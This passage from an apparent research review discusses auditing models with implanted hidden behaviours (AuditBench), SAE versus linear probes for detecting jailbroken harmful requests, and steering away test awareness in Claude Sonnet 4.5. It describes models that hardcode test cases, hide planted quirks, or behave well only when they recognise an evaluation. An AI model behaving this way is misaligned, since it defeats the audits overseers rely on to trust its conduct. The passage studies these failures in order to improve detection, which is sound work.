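The black-box results also vary with how the models were trained. Text completion with generated prompts found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models taught by documents, as expected, since those models learned from similar text. On models taught by conversations and trained with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only document-trained models would have made several tools look much better than they are.

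### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model received a fixed set of the tool's outputs and made ten guesses at once about the hidden behaviour. In another, a model that knew the behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

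One cause is that the agent may not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never called it. If a tool revealed the behaviour 80% of the time when called, but the agent called it in only a third of runs, the tool could change the outcome of at most 27% of runs. Tools can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and often pursued Petri's hypotheses, such as self-preservation.

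The agent may also fail to understand good evidence. For the model that hardcodes test cases, SAE features referred to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A low audit score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features are wrong.

Success at a downstream task is also limited evidence that an explanation is right. On one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. The SAE features concerned governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy and confirm the behaviour from the model's answers. A feature that was active on related text but played no part in the behaviour could have given the same hint.

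Improving a tool can reverse its result. *AuditBench* found steering towards honesty harmful, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new honesty vector, applied in a different way, raised the success rate on the models trained on documents from 42–44% without steering to 83–91%. This is about as high as the best black-box tool's success rate on the same kind of model. The result does not cover models trained on conversations, where white-box tools had failed to help.

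### Audits need an answer key

Scoring an audit requires knowing what there was to find. Sheshadri and colleagues know this only because they implanted the behaviours, so *AuditBench*, like other tests with planted facts, depends on the transfer assumption. The base model may also have other quirks, and an agent that reports one gets no credit even though the finding is true.

The answer key also depends on whether the behaviours were successfully implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used seven of these Qwen models, the ones that met their preregistered criteria for clearly showing the implanted behaviour.

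Kane and colleagues also tested their own auditing method on behaviours that nobody had planted. They train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable parameters change. If the behaviour is already there, a little training should be enough to bring it out. The score compares the result with unrestricted training:

recovered share = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

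The answer key for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, came from other researchers' large automated search for prompts that trigger odd behaviour. The search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

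This is a promising way to get an answer key without implants, though a search that finds nothing does not prove that a behaviour is absent. The comparison is also confounded, because developers train models not to be abusive or recommend drugs, and that training may itself make those behaviours harder to teach. Another test, on apparent distress in Gemma 3 27B, avoids this problem by using answering in Greek and mentioning birds as the comparison behaviours. The method also requires someone to suspect the behaviour first. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

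### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on requests disguised with others. They expected that a probe using only a few SAE features would pick out the concept of harm and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on new jailbreaks.

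Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues do not know why the SAE was worse than the linear probe at detecting harmful intent. The SAE may have missed a concept that the model has. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may work by combining many different concepts. In that case, the SAE could describe the model more faithfully despite being the worse detector. The experiment shows which method to use for this task, but not which one describes the model better.

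Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across 113 datasets. Averaged over the datasets, logistic regression on the activations beat probes on SAE features in every setting tested. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement. The earlier successes they cite each came from a study of one example. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the baseline. AxBench, another 2025 comparison, found that SAEs were not competitive with simple methods for steering a model's output.

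Results from 2026 mostly confirm this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces SAEs that beat earlier ones at sparse probing in SAEBench but are only marginally better on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, so success on one downstream benchmark did not fully carry over to another, even for the same kind of task. Lamsiyah and colleagues review a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed directly from activations scored 84.5, while one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two directions came from different layers, so the SAE may account for only part of the gap.

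*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) disputes what the probing results mean. It argues that SAEs fail because their encoders have to estimate all the active features in a single step, not because activations can't be described with a few features. In a toy example, a slower method that searches for the best combination of features for each input recovered all the true ones, while even SAEs trained with the right answers did not. Linear probes can also fail on new data when there are more features than dimensions. If the same holds for language models, the negative results are evidence against current encoders but leave open whether a few features can describe activations.

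SAEs did help Smith and colleagues discover, without looking for it, that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as closing brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too. Nanda concludes that SAEs are good for discovering unexpected things, while a purpose-built dataset works better for someone who already knows what to look for. Benchmarks with a fixed target may therefore miss the main benefit of SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in data with simple methods.

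### Useful but false, true but useless

Usefulness and faithfulness do not always coincide. The diagonal direction in the example above is useful because it reliably changes the answer, but the claim that the model uses it is false. Conversely, suppose a model detects plurals in two separate places, either of which is enough. The statement that it uses the first is true, but removing the first changes nothing. Anyone who judged the statement by whether it helps repair the model would wrongly reject it.

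The usual reply is that usefulness is often all that matters. An operator who wants to block harmful requests needs a probe that catches them, whether or not the model has a concept of harm. Developers who want a model to answer in French can measure how often it does. In such cases, requiring faithfulness would only add work.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability by downstream success will slowly change what researchers produce. Interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, yet researchers compare both on the same task scores, so work survives by beating the baselines rather than by leading to understanding. This is a reasonable worry about a field that measures nothing else, but a weaker objection for a developer with a specific problem, who has no reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't solve it.

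### Questions that behaviour cannot settle

Sometimes people want an explanation for its own sake. In the US, a rejection notice that names a factor the lender did not use breaks the rule on credit denials, even if the notice helps the applicant get credit next time.

In other cases, a single output from the model fits more than one explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* considers a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The masculine form may be a grammatical default, or the model may assume that doctors are men. Translating many sentences that differ only in the profession could show which. The pragmatic approach works well where such inputs exist, because the two explanations make different predictions about them.

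It works less well when researchers can't obtain inputs that would distinguish between the explanations. Nanda's main example of pragmatic success is such a case. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model might have become better behaved, or it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Both explanations predict the same test results. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector meant to represent awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

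The intervention was useful because it gave developers a reason to distrust the 0%. But what the 8% means depends on what the vector represents. If subtracting it only makes the model less aware of the test, the 8% is evidence of how the model would behave when it thinks nobody is testing it. If subtracting it also makes the model more willing to misbehave, the steering caused some of the misbehaviour. This is plausible because in *AuditBench*, steering towards honesty produced confessions to faults that the models did not have.

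Both readings predict a higher rate of misbehaviour, so observing one doesn't show which reading is correct. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help rule out general damage, but it wouldn't rule out the possibility that the vector mixes awareness of tests with good conduct. A better check would use models trained to misbehave at a known rate only when they see no sign of a test, together with models trained never to misbehave. The steering should recover the known rate in the first group and leave the rate in the second at zero.
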